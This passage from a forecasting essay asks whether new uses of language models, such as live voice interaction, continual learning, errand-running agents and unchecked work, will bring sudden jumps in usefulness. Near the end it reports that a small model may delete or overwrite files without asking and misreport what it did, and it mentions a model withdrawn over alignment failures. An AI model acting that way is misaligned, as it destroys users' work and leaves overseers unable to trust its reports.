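However, revenue can also follow a trend. Anthropic's had been growing roughly tenfold a year and reached about $4.6 billion in 2025. Extrapolating that growth would have predicted about $46 billion for 2026, and the total looks likely to be about $50 billion. That forecast would have required no knowledge of Opus 4.5 or coding agents, and it would have been far more accurate than the company's own target.

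It would also have looked reckless at the time, because two years of growth are very little data and few companies can grow tenfold three years running. The same method would have failed for a forecaster who assumed OpenAI would grow as fast as Anthropic. Choosing Anthropic after its success makes extrapolation look easier than it was.

None of these forecasts gave both a date and a size for the gain from a particular new way of using models. Epoch AI discussed agents that people could already use, Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated a trend, and both forecasts of a slowdown concerned training. Aschenbrenner's forecast that chatbots would become agents came closest. It got the direction right but didn't say how large the gain would be.

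## Candidates for the next jump, and whether it would be sudden

New ways of using language models keep arriving, and the main uncertainty is whether any of them will matter as much as chat and coding agents did. There are detailed arguments that two candidates would have a large effect: models that listen and speak at the same time, and models that keep learning from their work.

### Live two-way interaction

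An ordinary chatbot takes in nothing until its user has finished typing or speaking, and then nothing more until it has finished answering. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (May 2026) calls this a bottleneck. People can seldom explain everything they want in advance, so they work it out by watching, correcting and interrupting. The company argues that when the interface doesn't allow this, people drop out of work that still needs them. It compares the situation to settling a crucial disagreement by email.

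Most voice products only imitate a live conversation. A small separate program estimates when the speaker has finished, then passes the words to the model. That program responds only to sound, so if someone asks the model to count push-ups, the model may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because nobody speaks again.

Thinking Machines removed the separate program. Its model works in slices of 200 milliseconds, taking in a slice of sound, video and text and then producing a slice of output, which may be silence. Input and output form a single sequence, so the model also processes pauses and overlapping speech. At five slices a second, a ten-minute conversation has 3,000 points at which the model can speak, stop or keep quiet. It can therefore translate while someone is still talking, or interrupt when the speaker makes a mistake.

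A model that has to respond five times a second can't also reason for minutes, so a second model does the slow reasoning in the background. The first model passes it the whole conversation and brings in the results at a suitable moment.

The table compares the company's model with the best rival on four of the tests it reported.

| Test | What it measures | Thinking Machines | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
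| FD-bench V1 | Delay before a spoken reply | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| FD-bench V1.5 | Handling of interruptions, "uh-huh" and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Reasoning and following instructions in a spoken conversation | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| QIVD | Answering spoken questions about a video | 54.0% | 59.0% |

The model is much better than its rivals at timing and somewhat worse at thinking. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and suggests coaching athletes and monitoring surgery as uses that turn-taking rules out.

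Thinking Machines also tested abilities that it says no existing model has in any meaningful way. In one test, the model has to remind the user to breathe in and out every four seconds. In another, it has to say "start" and "stop" as a person in a video begins and ends an action. The tests are good evidence of a new ability, but none of them measures whether people finish their work sooner, which is what the bottleneck argument is about.

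Faster replies save very little time. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.18 seconds to reply in its fastest setting, so switching to the new model would save 78 seconds over a hundred exchanges. Earlier corrections could save far more. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes on each job, and in three jobs out of ten it takes a wrong turn after five minutes. A user who looks only at the end loses 25 minutes in each of those three jobs, or an average of 7.5 minutes across all ten. But if she has to watch for the whole half hour to catch the mistake, she spends more time than she saves. Live interaction therefore suits work that needs a person's judgement throughout. For long delegated jobs, the agent would have to alert the user at the right moments.

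Thinking Machines promised a limited preview within months and a wider release later in 2026, which apparently hadn't happened by early December. The company released a general model in July, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) still described the interaction system as something it had "previewed". The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* says November's model has no audio support. An even smaller model followed later that month and produces only text, according to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*.

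Larger companies released this kind of model first, as Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* had warned they could. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a voice model that listens while it speaks and passes harder questions to GPT-5.5. OpenAI made the voice model the default for ChatGPT's voice conversations. Google followed in September with voice models that keep talking while tools run in the background, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live, New Extended Thinking Voice AI Models*.

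The OpenAI release was a good opportunity to see a jump. More than 150 million people a week, roughly one in seven ChatGPT users, already talked or dictated to it, and those who used voice conversations got the new interface without installing anything. Five months later, there is no public sign of a jump in usefulness. OpenAI's testers strongly preferred GPT-Live to the old voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-tutoring company Speak reports that the tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often, and Yelp reports that its system handles calls better. These are real improvements, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI and from customers it chose to quote.

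Even if there had been a jump, it would have been hard to attribute to the interface, because users got a much better model on the same day. Willison (2026), who found GPT-Live very impressive, points out that the previous voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era.

The technology may matter more for supervising agents than for conversation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offers $100,000 grants for research on topics including how people can follow and steer a long-running agent as it works. Such supervision would address the review queues that built up when programmers began using agents.

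### Learning on the job

Continual learning means that a model keeps improving through its own work, as an employee does. Today's models normally stop learning when training ends, except within a session. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called this limitation the main reason that large companies weren't using them to transform their work. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. They often improved within a session as he corrected them, but they forgot his preferences when it ended.

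He thinks writing better instructions doesn't solve the problem. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became.

Patel predicted that solving continual learning would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". Copies of one model could do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so in effect a single system would be learning every job at once. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

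In the same essay he expected a "broken early version" first and plenty of warning before the full solution. By December 2025 he was stressing gradual progress, comparing continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt. GPT-3 could do this in 2020, and later models did it better, but no single release solved it.

The two positions are compatible if early versions are nearly worthless. If early versions are useful, much of the value arrives before the full solution does. The delegation example gives a rough idea of which is more likely. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of completing an hour-long task, people need 25 minutes to specify and check each task, and every week of work removes a fixed share of the remaining errors.

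| Errors removed each week | Success rate after six months | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 62% | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 87% | 27 minutes |
| 10% | 97% | 33 minutes |

Even the slowest learner more than doubles the saving, so companies would have good reason to sell weak versions and customers to buy them. But this depends heavily on the assumption that models learn steadily, because a model that learned a bad habit for every good one would produce no saving.

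Pooling what copies of a model learn is the part that could be sudden. If a thousand copies shared everything and never learned the same lesson twice, they would collect six months of experience in about an hour of work. But much of what Patel wanted from his tools can't come from a pool, because it concerns his own taste and audience. Businesses may also refuse to let a model carry lessons from their private files to a competitor. Knowledge of a particular workplace would therefore still take time to build up, even though general skills would spread quickly.

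The products of 2026 fit Patel's later view better. Agents now keep a workspace from one session to the next. Patel had complained that Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement after summarising a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. The Tribune reported that Thinking Machines said in November it had trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, using several ways of compressing earlier work. Customers can also train the company's models further on their own data, but someone has to prepare the data and run the training. Each of these helps with the problem Patel described, but none lets a model learn from ordinary feedback as it works.

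### Whole errands and new devices

Another candidate is an agent that can use a computer well enough to finish an errand alone. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel in 2025 that they expected reliable computer use by the end of 2026. In their example, someone says "Go do my taxes", and the agent finds the receipts, emails people for missing invoices, asks about doubtful expenses and files the return. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do this for his small business by 2028. Such an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training, and there is far less recorded computer use than text to learn from. Patel also said that impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 would not contradict his forecast.

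OpenAI's dots are the closest product on sale, but the user still has to confirm every payment. When they came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #188* that he was trying them and would report back if he found them useful.

OpenAI is also planning its own device. Few details are public, although MacRumors' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-Live to Make ChatGPT Voice Feel Like a Real Conversation* (2026) carries an October item in which OpenAI accuses a former employee of giving Apple confidential files about an unreleased product. A device that is always at hand could save people from describing what is in front of them, but ChatGPT has offered live video on phones since December 2024. The device would have to remove some obstacle that a phone doesn't, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

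### Weak versions and late inventions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that powerful AI won't appear without warning, because weaker versions will come first. A slightly worse version of an extremely valuable system is usually valuable too, so somebody will build it earlier. In the essay "Foom and Doom", the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to advance abruptly. A reply to the essay makes the same point as Christiano, but about new approaches. Early versions would perform poorly, companies would improve them, and the gains would merge into existing trends. Alexander similarly expects that a new approach would continue the old trend line.

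Live voice followed this course. ChatGPT went through two voice modes in which the user and the model took turns speaking. Small models that could listen and speak at once, such as Moshi, came before the large ones, and *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* lists four other companies that released live models between February and May 2026. People who used each version saw gradual progress that would look like a leap to someone who knew only the 2023 and 2026 products.

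Byrnes answers that simple inventions have often come many years later than they could have. Nobody builds even the weak version until someone has the idea, while chips, data and software keep improving. Whoever then has the idea can use all of those improvements at once.

Chain-of-thought prompting is a good example for his side. It needed only a large enough model, and GPT-3 was probably large enough in 2020, but the paper that made the technique widely known didn't come out until 2022. Trained reasoning is another example. Patel remarks that the method seems simple in retrospect, yet o1 came out a year and a half after GPT-4 (he rounds this up to two years). He concludes that simple ideas take a lot of engineering, which would explain the delay even if nobody had overlooked the idea.

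Both inventions produced modest jumps on tests. Chain of thought was worth about 11 months of progress by the compute-equivalent measure, and trained reasoning about nine months on the ECI. These two cases suggest that an idea that arrives a year or two late brings a jump of about a year, but they can't rule out the far larger change Byrnes has in mind.

Christiano's argument also works only if the weak versions are valuable and the public sees them. Auto-GPT was a weak version of a coding agent, but it gave most people no reason to expect Claude Code's success. Companies can also withhold their best models. Mowshowitz reports that alignment failures forced OpenAI to pull GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had several unreleased models by October. If every leading company held back its best model for six months while internal progress continued at 14 ECI points a year, the best public score would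 stay flat and then rise by seven points at once. That would be a bigger jump than the one at o1, though the companies' own staff would have seen only steady progress.

Christiano seems to have the better argument about the candidates named here, because companies are already working on all of them and selling early versions of most. Byrnes's argument applies best to an idea that hardly anyone is pursuing. Such an idea is unlikely to appear on a list of candidates, so if the next jump is sudden, it may well come from something nobody has named.

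### When people stop checking

On a third view, capability will grow gradually, but usefulness will jump once people no longer need to check the work. In the delegation example, a person spends 10 minutes specifying each hour-long task and 15 minutes checking the result, so even with a model that never fails, she can get through at most 2.4 times as much work as before. If she can safely skip the check, the limit rises to six times, though the model may have improved very little.

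Demirer and colleagues' weak-link formula suggests the same conclusion. Suppose a stage of production receives ten times as much work, and ρ is −3, as their data imply. The table shows how the stage's output changes as the weight of human effort in the formula, 1 − θ, shrinks.

| Weight of human effort | Growth in output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 1% | 4.5 times |
| None | 10 times |

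Output less than doubles when the weight falls from 50% to 10%, then increases almost fivefold when the last 10% is removed. On this model, automation can look disappointing for years and then raise output quickly near the end, even if human involvement declines at a steady pace.

This is the best argument for a sudden leap, but it treats all work as one task. People can sensibly stop checking only when failures are rare enough, and how rare depends on how much harm an unnoticed failure does. In the delegation example, a failure that the user catches takes an hour to redo. If an unnoticed one takes ten hours to fix, skipping the check saves time on average once fewer than about one job in 36 fails. If it takes a thousand hours, the failure rate has to fall below one in 4,000. People will therefore be able to stop checking holiday itineraries long before they can stop checking a company's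 accounts.

People can also stop checking gradually. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code, but they did not switch all at once from checking everything to checking nothing. Programmers did not reverse changes more often as the share fell.

People still have reason to check the work of current models. Thinking Machines warns that Inkling 2 Mini may delete or overwrite files without asking and may misreport what it has done, according to kv.by. The company recommends having a person confirm any action that might be irreversible. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model, and larger ones may be more careful, but mistakes like these make it risky to leave a job unchecked.

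A jump across many kinds of work at once would need a common cause. For example, insurers or regulators might agree to accept unchecked AI work throughout a profession. Usefulness would then jump on the date of that decision, a date forecasters could not predict from any benchmark.

### Early signs

The candidates would bend different curves, so a forecaster should watch different measures for each.

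| Candidate | Most likely process | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Live two-way interaction | Small level jump in usefulness | People finish the same job sooner than they do by taking turns with the same background model |
| Continual learning | Slope change | An experienced copy of a model outperforms a new copy, and its lead keeps growing |
| Agents that finish whole errands | Threshold effect | Completed errands rise sharply while general test scores rise at the usual rate |
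| Dedicated devices | Steady exponential | Owners start using models for much more than similar people with only a phone, which would be a sign of a level jump instead |
| Work without human checks | Threshold effects, at different times for different tasks | People review a smaller share of the work and faults do not become more common |

Continual learning is the most plausible source of faster-than-exponential growth, but only if models learn to do AI research better and then use that skill to build models that learn faster. The sign of such growth would be a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

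Continual learning also has the most practical test. A company could give the same hundred jobs, with the same instructions and files, to a new copy of a model and to one that had worked there for six months. If the experienced copy's lead appeared in the first week and then stayed the same, the model would have gained a better memory, which is a level jump. If the lead were still growing after six months, that would be evidence of a slope change, and this evidence could appear well before the company's revenue changed.
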